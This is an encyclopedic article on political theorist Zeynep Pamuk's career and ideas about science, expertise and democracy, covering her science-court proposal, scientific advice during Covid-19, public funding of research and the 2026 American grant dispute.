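# Zeynep Pamuk's career and work on science, expertise and artificial intelligence

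## Education, academic posts and prizes

Zeynep Pamuk is a political theorist at the University of Oxford, where she is Associate Professor in Contemporary Political Theory and a Professorial Fellow of Nuffield College. Political theory is the study of how societies should organise and justify power, and Pamuk works on the power that comes with expert knowledge. She has written about scientific advice to governments, public funding of research, limits on dangerous research and, more recently, governments' use of algorithms to make decisions. Throughout this work, she asks how citizens can govern themselves when policy depends on knowledge they cannot check.

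In the Democracy Paradox interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), Pamuk said that science and democracy are in tension because science draws its authority from truth and democracy from agreement among citizens, with no guarantee that the two will coincide. She suspects that no society can fully remove this tension. Science is also never the whole truth. Scientists decide which assumptions to make and how much evidence is enough, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who live with the resulting policy. Pamuk calls these decisions value judgments and avoids the word "bias" because it suggests prejudice.

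One of Pamuk's examples comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. After nuclear fallout reached the region, scientists told sheep farmers that the effects would pass in about three weeks. The forecast failed because the scientists had assumed the wrong type of soil, and farmers faced losing whole flocks. In her account, the farmers could not have named the soil type or predicted the effect themselves, but they could see that events were not following the forecast, and they had no part in the decision. In her view, the two groups depended on each other, because the scientists had the training and the farmers knew the place.

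Technocracy is rule by people with technical knowledge instead of citizens or their elected representatives. Few modern democracies would openly accept it, and the usual safeguard is a division of labour that scholars associate with the German sociologist Max Weber: experts assess the facts neutrally, while citizens and their representatives supply the values. In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), Pamuk rejected this model because it presupposes that scientific inquiry is free of values. If experts' values already shape the facts they present, the experts have made part of the political choice before any politician sees the advice. *Judging the Science*, a review of her later book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar danger, in which experts who claim technical, inaccessible knowledge about broad areas of life may take decisions away from the people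 "whether intentionally or not".

Pamuk does not accept every argument against technocracy. In "What Follows from the Problem of Ignorance?", Pamuk (2021) responded to the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who had blamed the limits of technocracy on "ideational heterogeneity", meaning that people's ideas differ so much that experts struggle to predict their behaviour. She objected that Friedman gave no evidence that this matters much, whether more than or alongside better-known problems such as missing data, poor measurement and researchers' bias. She also doubted his remedy, "exitocracy", in which people deal with problems mainly by leaving whatever does not work for them. She argued that someone could share all of Friedman's doubts about expert knowledge and favour radical collective action instead.

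Pamuk studies both science for policy and policy for science. Science for policy is the use of research in political decisions, as when a government asks epidemiologists whether to order a lockdown. Policy for science is the set of decisions governments make about which research to fund, regulate or forbid. Levie (2024), in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, singled out her treatment of the two as interdependent, and one of her remarks to Democracy Paradox shows why. Much of what scientists know about the regional and local effects of climate change comes from the Western world, and few models deal with African countries, which are among those some of the effects will hit hardest. A local politician there who asks for advice runs into a gap left by earlier choices about research, which scientists cannot fill at that point by advising better.

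### From Yale to Oxford

According to her curriculum vitae, Pamuk won a gold medal in 2007 at the International Philosophy Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. She received a bachelor's degree in ethics, politics and economics from Yale in 2011, magna cum laude and with distinction in the subject. She did her graduate work in Harvard's political science department, called the Department of Government, and received a master's degree in November 2016 and a doctorate in May 2017.

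In 2015–16, Pamuk was a graduate fellow at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, with a full year's funding. She also held the Eugene P. Beard Fellowship in Ethics, which goes to one of the Center's graduate fellows, and turned down a fellowship for the same year at the Ash Center for Democracy and Innovation.

From 2017 to 2020 Pamuk was Supernumerary Fellow in Politics at St John's College, Oxford, a post additional to the college's regular fellowships. She was then an assistant professor of political science at the University of California, San Diego (2020–22), and an assistant professor in the Department of Government at the London School of Economics (2022–23). In September 2023 she returned to Oxford to join the Department of Politics and International Relations and Nuffield College, as the University of Oxford had announced in *Zeynep Pamuk to join DPIR*. By then she had added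 the effects of artificial intelligence and automation on democracy to her research interests, which already included expertise.

Her position had not changed by the autumn of 2026. The same two Oxford titles appear in Haymarket Books' notice of an issue of *Boston Review*, an American magazine of politics and ideas, dated 22 September 2026, and in the University of Oxford's profile *Zeynep Pamuk*, which is recent enough to mention her essay in that issue.

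Pamuk gave a talk on governing with algorithms at the House of Commons Library, which serves the British Parliament, in May 2023. Levie reports that she has also discussed her research with the Danish National Ethics Council and the European Union's scientific advisory body. She told him that in her book she had wanted to "stay close to real politics, to real institutions". Her career partly reflects that aim, as she has made concrete proposals for new institutions since she was a doctoral student.

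### The dissertation and its origins

Pamuk came to study the relationship between science and politics through climate change. She told Undark, in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, that she had noticed "great scholarship on climate change" with little uptake, and had wondered what made the interaction of science and politics "so pathological". She found that few scholars, and especially few political scientists, were asking this question.

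The common answer at the time was that citizens were ignorant of science or in denial about it. Pamuk thought this too narrow. She wanted to study how the choices that scientists and science administrators make during research, long before the public debate, shape that debate. She gave this account after her book came out, so it may be tidier than the events were. But it fits her dissertation, where she lists climate change first among the issues, ahead of biotechnology, obesity, nuclear weapons and environmental safety.

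The dissertation's full title is *Examining the Experts: Science, Values, and Democracy*, and it is dated 11 May 2017. Pamuk's central claim is that democracies must subject scientific claims to critical public scrutiny before basing policy on them. She defends it on epistemic grounds, which concern the quality of the knowledge, and on democratic grounds, which concern who gets to decide. She organized the dissertation around the challenges this position has to meet.

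Pamuk begins with the philosophy of science. Many philosophers hold that scientific knowledge is uncertain and that values play a part in producing it. It does not immediately follow that citizens should have a say, since scientists might simply criticise one another more thoroughly. Pamuk therefore had to show why scrutiny of science should be democratic as well as scientific, and what citizens could accomplish by it.

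In practice, citizens and experts do not meet as equals, because experts have more knowledge and authority, and the wider public debate often distorts complex issues. In *Examining the Experts*, Pamuk proposes addressing this with a science court, a public hearing where scientists who disagree argue a policy question. A jury of randomly selected citizens hears the evidence and reaches a view.

Pamuk takes the available science as given until the last part of her argument. The agenda for political debate on science depends largely on earlier decisions about which research to pursue and how, and funders make most of those decisions. A jury can weigh only the research that exists. She therefore works out what kinds of democratic influence over public research funding would be proper. By the time she left Harvard, her work covered both halves of her subject, scientific advice and research funding.

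Pamuk was already speaking on her main themes between 2015 and 2017. The earliest talk on her list, "Epistemic Authority and Evidentiary Standards", was about the standing of experts and how much evidence is enough. She gave it at Harvard in October 2015 and at three other venues the following spring. In December 2015 she presented "Can a Democracy Limit Scientific Inquiry?" to the Safra Center's graduate fellows. She presented "A Proposal for a Science Court with a Citizen Jury" at Harvard's political theory workshop in March 2017, two months before she finished her doctorate. In October and November of that year, by then at St John's, she presented a paper on the public funding of science in Norwich, London and Oxford.

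Pamuk did not make the question about limits one of the dissertation's three parts. She returned to it in a May 2018 talk on governing new technologies under uncertainty and in a 2021 article on restricting science under uncertainty. Judging by the titles, she developed her ideas about restricting research separately, alongside the thesis, and later joined them to it.

Pamuk had a developed theory of expertise before she wrote at any length about artificial intelligence. It is not among the issues she listed in 2017, and no title from those early talks refers to it. According to King's College London, the subjects of her 2021 book, *Politics and Expertise*, include artificial intelligence, pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons. The first talk on her list with algorithms in its title dates from November 2022.

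### Prizes and publications

In August 2018 the British Academy (2018) announced that Pamuk had won that year's Brian Barry Prize in Political Science. The Academy awards the prize annually, with Cambridge University Press and the *British Journal of Political Science*, for an excellent unpublished essay in political science. Pamuk won for *Justifying Public Funding for Science* (2018), which examines the reasons others have given for state support of research. Barry, a political philosopher and a founding editor of the journal, had studied how democracy and justice bear on the provision of public goods, and Pamuk told St John's College, Oxford that she was proud to continue this work in her own research on science. Also in 2018, Harvard's Department of Government nominated her dissertation for the Leo Strauss Award, which the American Political Science Association gives for the best dissertation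 in political philosophy.

Pamuk then won the American Political Science Association's First Book Award in 2022 for *Politics and Expertise: How to Use Science in a Democratic Society*. The award is for a first book in political theory or political philosophy by an early-career scholar, according to the association's *Foundations of Political Theory Section Award Recipients*. The other winner that year was Erin Pineda of Smith College, for a book on civil disobedience and the American civil rights movement. Pamuk's book grew out of her dissertation and her research at St John's. It covers science from research funding to its use in decisions and new technologies. Greek and Turkish translations appeared in 2023.

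Lists of her publications disagree about some dates. Her curriculum vitae still lists her article on artificial intelligence and judgment as forthcoming, though it came out in 2023. Her University of Oxford profile lists *Beyond transparency* as forthcoming, but the *Journal of Politics* published it on 6 October 2025. The table corrects both entries and leaves out book reviews and most of her magazine writing.

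| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 online, 2019 in print | "Justifying Public Funding for Science", *British Journal of Political Science* | Reasons for state support of research |
| 2020 | "The People vs. the Experts", *Contemporary Political Theory* | Part of an exchange on populism and technocracy |
| 2021 online, in the volume for 2020 | "What Follows from the Problem of Ignorance?", *Critical Review* | Limits of technocracy |
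| 2021 | "Risk and Fear", *Journal of Applied Philosophy* | Restricting research under uncertainty |
| 2021 | *Politics and Expertise*, Princeton University Press | Science in a democracy, from funding to use |
| 2022 | "COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice", *Perspectives on Politics* | Expert advice in the pandemic |
| 2022 | "The Promises and Perils of Predictive Politics", *European Journal of Political Theory* | Prediction in politics |
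| 2023 | "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment", *Ethics & International Affairs* | Machines and human judgment |
| 2025 | "Beyond Transparency", *The Journal of Politics* | Explaining and contesting government algorithms |
| 2026 | "How to Save Science", *Boston Review* | American science under the Trump administration |
| Forthcoming | "Disagreement, Expertise, and Democratic Intelligence", *Critical Review* | Disagreement and expertise |

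After taking up algorithms, Pamuk returned to the funding of research in *How to Save Science*, a *Boston Review* essay responding to the Trump administration's attacks on American science. She calls science "the precondition of democratic government in modern societies". She argues that people who defend research only for its contribution to growth or medicine miss this, because citizens also rely on scientific knowledge when they deliberate about politics and hold policymakers to account.

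## Scientific advice and the science court

In *Science on Trial*, the first chapter of *Politics and Expertise*, Pamuk describes the Italian town of L'Aquila in early 2009, where residents had felt small tremors daily for three months and wanted to know whether to leave. A seismologist consulted by officials said that a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. A civil protection official then told a press conference that, according to the scientific community, there was "no danger". The earthquake that followed killed 309 people. Seismologists had no accepted method for predicting it. Pamuk objects that officials replaced an uncertain estimate with a reassurance, so residents could not decide for themselves how much risk to run.

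Pamuk argues that even honest and careful advice can narrow what citizens are able to choose. She starts from the fact that no number of observations can prove a general claim. Scientists must therefore judge when they have enough evidence to accept one, and that judgment depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Someone who fears missing a real danger will ask for less evidence of it than someone who fears a false alarm. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Scientists also choose which questions to study and which effects to include in a model, and they describe results in words such as "harm" or "damage", which imply a value judgment. These choices do not make their findings false, but they are the reason her dissertation claims that experts make part of the political choice before any politician sees the advice.

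### What the Imperial College model counted

The Covid-19 pandemic, which began after Pamuk had written most of the book, gave her a detailed example. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published "Report 9", which helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown. *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad* (Northcott 2022) explains that the team adapted its influenza model, which simulated contacts between individuals at home, at school, at work and in the community. The team added estimates of Covid-19's incubation period, fatality rate and reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects.

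The team then compared two policies. Suppression uses restrictions to push the reproduction number below one, so the epidemic shrinks. Mitigation uses milder measures to slow the spread while immunity builds up in the population. The team estimated that demand for intensive care under any feasible version of mitigation would exceed the country's capacity at least tenfold. Levie reports that the team projected 500,000 deaths in the UK if there were no intervention and people did not change their behaviour.

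Levie also notes that the team left out the possible benefits of quick testing, contact tracing and isolation. They counted deaths rather than using a finer measure such as quality-adjusted life years, which weights the years people live by their health. In *Politics and expertise*, a blog post that shares the book's title, Pamuk (2022) lists other gaps in this model and an early American one. Neither covered the mental and physical toll of isolation, domestic violence, delayed treatment for other diseases, missed childhood vaccinations or the economic effects. The modellers also did not study how the effects differed between groups in the population. A minister who relied on these figures alone would have seen the lives a lockdown might save but none of the harm it might do. A fuller model might still have supported the lockdown, perhaps with more help for the people it hurt most.

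Epidemiologists also disagreed about whether a model like this was good enough to act on. Jonathan Fuller, writing in Boston Review in May 2020, saw a contest between two philosophies of scientific knowledge. As *When are models "just a model"?* (Hellewell, 2020) summarises the debate, clinical epidemiologists favour large randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign an intervention by chance and compare the results, while public health epidemiologists accept a wider range of data and methods, including models. In Pamuk's account, these standards of evidence also reflect different values. The public health side would rather risk an unnecessary intervention than act too late, while the clinical side worries more about misguided interventions. Public health epidemiologists could therefore treat the Imperial projections as grounds for a lockdown, and clinical epidemiologists could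 object that too many of the assumptions were guesses.

The model's accuracy was also a problem. Northcott finds its results poor, though scholars still dispute parts of the record. He cites work arguing that it greatly overestimated deaths and intensive-care use in Sweden and Florida. Ferguson, drawing on the same model, told Parliament in late March that British deaths would stop at about 20,000, which was far too low. Public scrutiny of such a model would have to test its accuracy as well as the priorities built into it.

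### Neutral or useful

*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), a journal article that appeared in print in 2022, examines advisory committees, the groups of experts who make recommendations to a government on scientific questions. Pamuk argues that these committees cannot fully meet the public expectation that they be both useful and neutral about moral and political values. To give useful advice, members must decide which findings matter, how to simplify them and which errors to guard against, and these decisions require some view of what the government should achieve. For instance, a cautious minister needs a model that gives more weight to bad outcomes. If members keep strictly to the best-supported findings, they may leave out an unlikely disaster that citizens would care about a great deal.

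Her clearest case is American advice on masks. In February and March 2020 scientists did not know whether the coronavirus spread through fine airborne particles, or from people without symptoms. Overstating the value of masks might leave health workers short of them, while understating it might lead more people to catch the disease. The government's senior advisers weighed these risks on the public's behalf and announced only the result. Anthony Fauci, the best known of them, said there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". When the same advisers recommended masks in April, the new advice did not catch on. Pamuk thinks it would have done better if they had admitted from the start that there was a case for masks. This is plausible, but President Trump was insisting that masks were voluntary, so it is hard to tell how much damage the advisers' earlier certainty did.

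Some philosophers want scientists to keep making these value judgments, but more responsibly. Heather Douglas argues that advisers should consider the consequences of being wrong and, where possible, apply the public's values instead of their own. Pamuk answers that the public often has no settled values on new questions for scientists to apply. Mark Brown proposes balancing different social perspectives on the committee. But someone must decide which perspectives are relevant before the committee has worked out what is at stake, and a few experts cannot represent a whole society. Pamuk therefore asks how outsiders could examine the committee's advice, instead of trying to solve the dilemma inside the committee.

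### Published dissent

Her first remedy is the minority opinion, a published statement by committee members who disagree with the majority's advice. She takes the idea from the US Supreme Court. The dissenters would explain which assumptions they reject and what they would advise instead, whereas publishing the committee's votes would show only that members disagreed. The majority might argue more carefully if they knew a colleague could expose their weak points, and journalists, campaigners and opposition parties would have an expert's help in questioning the government. The committee could still deliberate in private, where people speak more frankly. It would publish only the disagreements that remained at the end.

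In an early example from 1801, the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two tunnel projects for the Saint-Quentin Canal. Previously, inspectors had listened to technical reports and made such decisions themselves. Alexander Stern recounts in his review for Issues in Science and Technology that the engineers decided they were not qualified to make the final choice and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions. This enraged Napoleon, who still had to choose. Levie adds that many of the engineers had hesitated over the riskier design. Pamuk thinks they were right not to make the final choice, because engineering alone could not settle how much risk France should take.

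The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows what can happen when scientific advisers don't voice dissent. After one soldier died, the director of the Centers for Disease Control polled his advisory committee by telephone and got its members to agree to vaccinate every citizen. Several later admitted that they had thought a pandemic unlikely. No pandemic came, but by the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, which turned out to be associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nervous system. Pamuk told Democracy Paradox that Congress had approved about $135 million with very little information about the science.

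Pamuk found no official committee that published a written dissent during the Covid-19 pandemic, but she points to two similar cases. Prominent British scientists set up Independent SAGE as a rival to SAGE, the government's advisory group. They streamed some of their meetings and published all their advice, and Pamuk credits them with pushing the official group to become more open. In the United States, the committee on vaccination held its meetings in public. It first proposed vaccinating essential workers before older people, partly because more of them came from the minorities that the disease had hit hardest. Critics replied that thousands more people would die under this plan, and the committee moved people over 75 up the list. In both cases the criticism came from outside the committee, so they are good evidence for openness but weaker evidence for written dissents by committee members.

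### Kantrowitz's court and Pamuk's

Pamuk's second remedy is the science court, which she first proposed in her dissertation. It is a collective remedy, whereas Jeffrey Friedman's doubts about experts led him to favour individual exit. The original idea came from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz in the 1960s and 1970s. *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (Pamuk, 2022) explains that scientists would defend rival positions and cross-examine each other in front of a panel of scientist judges. President Ford and 28 scientific organisations supported the idea. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) describes the version that a presidential task force drew up in 1976. The judges would come from neighbouring disciplines with no part in the dispute, and their report would have no legal force. They would rule only on the facts, leaving politicians to discuss values afterwards.

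In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota tried to use a science court in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland, but the court never met. According to Levie, the farmers saw it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. Their suspicion is understandable, since scientists could estimate the line's effects but could not determine whether the farmers should have to live with them. The federal plan also faded after Ford lost the presidency to Jimmy Carter.

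Pamuk keeps the adversarial hearing but changes most of the rest. Her court considers policy questions with a large scientific component, and the participants argue about facts and values together. Citizens set the agenda by petition, and a citizen jury replaces the scientist judges. In a 2022 review of the book for the London School of Economics, Mikołaj Szafrański writes that Pamuk uses a jury because it expresses popular sovereignty, brings in local knowledge and community values, and teaches the jurors how the process works.

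Banks concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory disputes among scientists, but not once a controversy had reached the public. This is awkward for Pamuk, because a petition system would bring forward disputes that are already public. Her best answer is that Banks studied a court run by scientists, which was what the Minnesota farmers disliked about it. Whether a citizen jury would have won them over is unknown. The nearest thing to a trial run is a course that began at the University of Minnesota in 2018. Students argue opposing sides of an issue, such as federal investment in nuclear power, before local volunteers, according to Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?*. SciCourt's *Science Court Mission* says they spend a whole semester on one case. The format evidently works in a classroom, but no government decision, such as whether to build a power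 line, depends on the verdict.

### A lockdown case from petition to verdict

Suppose that, during a pandemic, campaigners want a strict national lockdown instead of looser rules. They first collect signatures for a petition. Pamuk prefers yes-or-no questions, so they might ask whether the government should impose the lockdown. The petitioners then build their case and recruit scientists to testify, with some public money and probably some help from interest groups. The court's government-paid staff take the opposite side and find scientists to argue for looser rules.

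At the hearing, the petitioners might call one of the Imperial modellers, and the staff might call a clinical epidemiologist who doubts the model's assumptions and a psychiatrist who has studied isolation. The scientists cross-examine one another, and the jurors can question them too. The modeller and the epidemiologist would each have to answer the question that is hardest for them, which they can avoid in the present system. The modeller would have to explain why the figures leave out depression and missed operations, and the epidemiologist would have to say how many deaths would be acceptable while everyone waited for better evidence.

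The jurors are chosen at random from the area the policy covers, in this case the whole country. Pamuk intends them to bring their own political beliefs. After deliberating, they choose one of the two policies, and their verdict goes to politicians or an agency as a recommendation. The verdict shows which view the jurors found reliable enough to act on for now, but it does not settle the scientific debate, and strong new evidence could justify another hearing.

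A court like this would have been little use at the start of the pandemic. On 20 March 2020 SAGE thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, which left no time for petitions and juries. The court is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to keep schools closed for another term. Pamuk argues that scrutiny matters more in an emergency, because scientists are working with hurried evidence and the policy needs public cooperation. That is a good defence of minority opinions, which a committee can publish with its advice, but a weaker one of a court that needs weeks to assemble.

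### Distrust, ignorance and a verdict without force

Many scientists would worry that public disagreement teaches people to ignore experts and lets politicians pick whichever one suits them. Pamuk replies that a confident consensus does more damage when it turns out to be wrong. She told Undark that people who watch scientists disagree also see what is not in dispute, such as whether vaccines work at all. She also cites research showing that people do not lose trust in findings when scientists report uncertainty, especially if they give it in numbers. But reporting a margin of error differs from contradicting another scientist in public, so this research addresses only part of the worry. Pamuk says her critics assume the worst of politicians and the best of scientists. That is fair, though a minister looking for an excuse would still find an official dissent convenient. She admits that nobody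 can settle the matter without trying her proposals. Her case against always demanding unity is strong, but she has less support for the claim that open dissent would usually raise trust.

Jurors may also know too little to judge. Pamuk agrees that they would need some scientific literacy, such as knowing the difference between a virus and a bacterium, but not a doctorate. In the book she relies on a study of American trials from the 1950s and 1960s, which suggested that judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in most cases. But judges are usually laypeople in epidemiology too, so their agreement with juries does not show that either could follow an argument about disease models. Szafrański objects that courts may choose jurors differently now, and that the trial of one person is a poor guide to a dispute that divides a country. Stern is more persuaded, because Pamuk also draws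 on research into other small citizen bodies that have handled complex decisions well. Her reply succeeds when jurors are mainly deciding which risks to accept, but it is much weaker when the answer depends on a technical error that the opposing scientists fail to expose.

Inequality among citizens is a harder problem for the petition than for the jury. In a review for *The Review of Politics*, Cole (2023) objects that Pamuk treats the public as a single body and never explains how to stop the richest and best educated from dominating public input. Random selection gives poorer citizens a chance of sitting on the jury. But collecting signatures and recruiting experts take money and organisation, and groups with neither may never get their question heard.

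Another risk, which Stern raises, is that politicians will ignore the verdict. Pamuk does not want to make it binding, because the jurors are unelected and most citizens have no part in choosing them. She suggests requiring the government to consider the recommendation and to hold another science court if it rejects the advice. She also expects the verdict to influence public opinion. If the jury sides with the majority, it exposes a government that is ignoring the public, and if it sides with a minority, it strengthens the dissent. Almost any verdict would then count as a success, which makes her claim hard to test. The French citizens' convention on climate gives less reason for optimism. Pamuk told Levie that it was more radical and more influential than people expected, but she accepts that President Macron broke his promise to send all its proposals to the legislature. Her reason for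 keeping the verdict advisory is sound, but her remedy for being ignored is not yet strong enough, since a government that has rejected one verdict can reject the next.

Szafrański doubts that the losing side would accept the court. He borrows the lawyer Jacques Vergès's phrase "trial of rupture" for a trial in which people contest the state's authority instead of arguing the case. The Minnesota farmers did something close to this when they refused to take part. A citizen jury addresses the farmers' complaint about unelected experts, but not the objection that the state has no right to impose a lockdown, whatever a jury says.

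Levie's main objection is that Pamuk addresses the wrong problem. He thinks the central problem is that misinformation has destroyed trust even where scientists agree, as on climate change, and that a science court could make extreme views look respectable. Pamuk answers that misinformation spreads partly because the people behind it speak to the public's fears and values, while scientists present a policy as if it were fact. She supports rebuttal campaigns by scientific organisations, but thinks that better communication alone comes too late. She also argues that the court's procedures would keep out cranks and expose popular falsehoods to expert criticism. Without such a forum, she writes, "even more people may begin to find these views credible".

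Stern supports her on this point. He observes that fact-checks mostly reach people who already disbelieve the falsehood, and that they can look like an attempt by experts to regain control. But a science court might have the same limited audience, and Stern also worries that the most extreme and best organised groups could take it over. Pamuk explains well why corrections fail, but she has not shown that people who distrust scientists would watch the hearing or believe the jury.

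## Public funding and limits on risky research

In "Justifying Public Funding for Science", the prize essay that appeared in print in 2019, Pamuk asks why taxpayers should pay for research and who should decide where the money goes. She begins with two studies that Fox News had mocked as a waste of federal money, one of duck genitalia and one of shrimp exercising on a miniature treadmill. In 2017, the Trump administration raised a different objection when it proposed cutting climate research, which it considered incompatible with a strong economy and the nation's demand for energy. Pamuk thinks the usual defences of science can partly answer the charge of waste, but are of little use against a government that regards the findings themselves as harmful.

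### Why taxpayers should pay

The engineer Vannevar Bush's report *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945) shaped American science funding after the Second World War. Bush promised jobs, higher wages, better crops and cures for disease if scientists could spend public money on whatever made them curious. Pamuk finds this arrangement odd because the public's benefit justified the spending, but the public had little say in what counted as a benefit. Bush also had no evidence that following scientists' curiosity was the best way to benefit the public, because nobody had tried funding basic research on that scale.

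Michael Polanyi, a scientist who became a philosopher, offered a possible defense of scientists' control over research funding. He argued that nobody can predict where the next great discovery will come from, so officials who try to steer research will fail. He also compared science to a jigsaw puzzle in which only the people working on it can see the next move. Pamuk accepts that discovery is unpredictable, but observes that this would support equal shares for everyone, or a random draw, just as well as control by scientists. Polanyi's defense therefore depends on the claim that only scientists can see the next move, which Thomas Kuhn undermined in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of methods, standards and assumptions, and resist ideas that threaten it.

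Kuhn trusted scientists to produce the anomalies that eventually overturn a paradigm. Pamuk is less confident, because scientists who control grants can defend their paradigm by refusing to fund its rivals. She says that Kuhn's revolutionaries, from Copernicus to Einstein, worked before a professional community could exclude them. The claim is doubtful for Einstein, who published in an established physics journal, but he did not need a large grant to develop his theories.

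The philosopher John Rawls would have objected to Bush for another reason. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguished spending that justice requires from optional spending, and counted science, like the arts, as optional. He wanted the taxes for optional goods to be divided in a way everyone could accept, so that nobody paid for a benefit they did not want. Pamuk replies that people would then understate how much they valued a project in order to pay less, and the state would provide too little. Brian Barry preferred to decide such spending by a fair vote, with opera lovers helping to pay for football stadiums and football fans for opera houses. Rawls later took a similar view. Pamuk sees nothing undemocratic in stopping an expensive line of research if voters decide it is not worth its cost.

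Pamuk's main objection to Rawls is that he groups science with opera, which people can ignore if they dislike it. Nobody can opt out of a finding about the climate, because modern governments treat science as the authority on what is true. Findings therefore affect which policies look reasonable to everyone, including people who never wanted the research. Pamuk bases her argument on political interests that all citizens share. She does not appeal to the nobility of seeking truth, because that would be the kind of private ideal that Rawls refused to impose on taxpayers.

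Officials in dictatorships and democracies alike need reliable knowledge to make policies that work. Citizens in a democracy also need knowledge that does not come from the state, so they can challenge officials who say the facts are on their side. Research also affects which problems and solutions reach the political debate. Climate scientists, for instance, concentrated at first on causes and predictions. Money for research on adapting to a warmer climate lagged for years, which left governments with fewer ways to respond.

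Pamuk argues that if justice requires a state to help the victims of climate disasters, it also requires the state to fund the research that makes this help possible, even though nobody can be sure beforehand that a project will succeed. For other research, she suggests adding a third category to Rawls's two, for goods that a well-functioning democracy needs. This argument supports climate science better than it supports the duck study, because much research never bears on a political decision. Defenders of such research would still have to appeal to unpredictable benefits or win a vote.

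### Priorities, lotteries and a later check

Pamuk's reasons for funding science conflict over who should distribute the money. Citizens should have more control over research because it shapes the political agenda. But they also need findings they can rely on, and scientists are better at telling a sound proposal from a poor one. Politicians may abandon a project before it produces results, or stop it because they fear its findings.

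She therefore wants citizens' values to decide how much goes to each field, as they do when a country chooses between schools and hospitals. Experts would advise on where progress is likely. She disagrees with the many people who would let scientists divide the money within each field, because scientists would then determine the range of possible answers to a political problem, and citizens who dislike all of those answers cannot produce new science. Citizens and officials would set up and oversee a system that keeps rival approaches alive, but they would not pick individual grants. Polanyi had compared science to a free market, and Pamuk replies that science needs something like antitrust law to prevent monopolies.

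Her suggestions include reserving money for unconventional approaches and giving non-experts seats on funding committees. Agencies could also distribute part of their money by lottery among proposals that meet a quality standard. For example, if an agency finds 50 of 100 proposals good enough to fund but can afford only 20, it could give grants to the 15 that reviewers like best and draw the other five at random from the remaining 35. A sound proposal that reviewers ranked thirtieth, perhaps because it challenged their own theory, would have a one-in-seven chance of funding, compared with none under the usual ranking.

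A lottery of this kind protects dissenting proposals only if reviewers first admit them to the draw. Scientists who cannot recognise a good challenge to their paradigm may judge that it falls below the standard and exclude it. The lottery therefore works best alongside Pamuk's other suggestions, particularly giving committee seats to scientists from other disciplines, who have less to lose if the paradigm is overturned.

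Pamuk argues that public input at the start of research cannot replace scrutiny of the findings when they are used to make policy. In a passage that Issues in Science and Technology quotes, she says the only way to keep researchers' own purposes from determining policy is "to submit scientific findings to scrutiny at the decision stage". She prefers to do this in the science court, where gaps in the evidence might also help funders decide what to support next.

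### The American grant dispute of 2026

This theory faced a harder test in the Trump administration's second term. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended nearly 5,900 grants in 2025, Scientific American reported. On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget published a 412-page proposed rule on federal grants, according to *Foreclosing on the future* in Pearls and Irritations. Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wrote in a reply to Pamuk that the rule would make peer review, in which other scientists assess a proposal, purely advisory. It would also put political appointees in charge of awards and let the government end a grant whenever it no longer matched the administration's priorities, according to his reply, which the Ford School of Public Policy republished as *The unitary executive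 assault* (2026). A guest on Science Friday said that every project would face regular political review and that international collaboration would become extremely difficult.

In *How to Save Science*, Pamuk argues that the rule would replace "the unaccountable judgment of scientific elites" with the equally unaccountable judgment of presidential appointees, who could end research "for convenience". Citizens would gain no more say over the direction of research, so the rule only superficially resembles the shift of power from scientists to politics that she had wanted. Her earlier article adds a reason to distrust the appointees in particular. A government that stops research on a pressing issue also deprives citizens of the evidence they would need to criticise its policy.

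Bagenstos argues that Congress is using democratic power when it tells appointees to defer to scientists, provided that it can take the authority back. A defender of the rule could point out that voters elect the president and not peer reviewers, but voters also elect Congress, which had required peer review at the NIH and the National Science Foundation and had specifically required funding for some of the topics the administration cut. Nor does a vote for a president endorse each of that president's views on research. Bagenstos served in the Biden administration and is hardly neutral, but his argument holds. By the same reasoning, Pamuk's word "unaccountable" seems too strong for reviewers who work under a law that Congress can change. Bagenstos welcomes her proposal for citizen oversight juries, alongside closer supervision by Congress.

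Pamuk also rejects *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios favours research projects organised around practical goals, which she might have welcomed if citizens chose the goals. But the report relies heavily on AI, gives more weight to commercial incentives and shifts funding to the private sector. Pamuk says these changes would further erode the public interest that publicly funded science should serve. Her objection would stand even if AI did excellent research, because it concerns whose questions the research answers. AI need not have this effect, since a public agency could use it to pursue priorities that citizens had set. The risk is greater when companies supply the tools and also receive more of the funding.

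### When society bears the risk

Citizens may also want to stop some research altogether. *Risk and Fear* (Pamuk, 2021) examines calls to halt work on technologies such as killer robots and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight. Such research is risky because its results or uses could seriously harm society, even if nobody in the study is harmed.

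Most arguments for stopping such research are slippery-slope arguments: research will lead to deployment, deployment would be badly wrong, so the research should not begin. Critics reply that the research may never lead to deployment, or that society could stop later. Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty usually makes it hard to prove either side right. She asks what society may do in the meantime, when people are unsure about both the likely effects and how to judge them.

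Pamuk starts from the ethics of research on human subjects. Before a medical trial begins, a committee of experts and laypeople weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits. *Balancing uncertain risks and benefits in human subjects research* (2009) describes how these committees take a precautionary approach to uncertain risks, so a researcher cannot dismiss a danger just because nobody has measured it yet. The argument for extending this protection to the public is that if a possible injury to one volunteer can stop an experiment, a possible injury to thousands of people outside the laboratory should count too. Those people are also in a worse position because, unlike the volunteer, they did not agree to take part.

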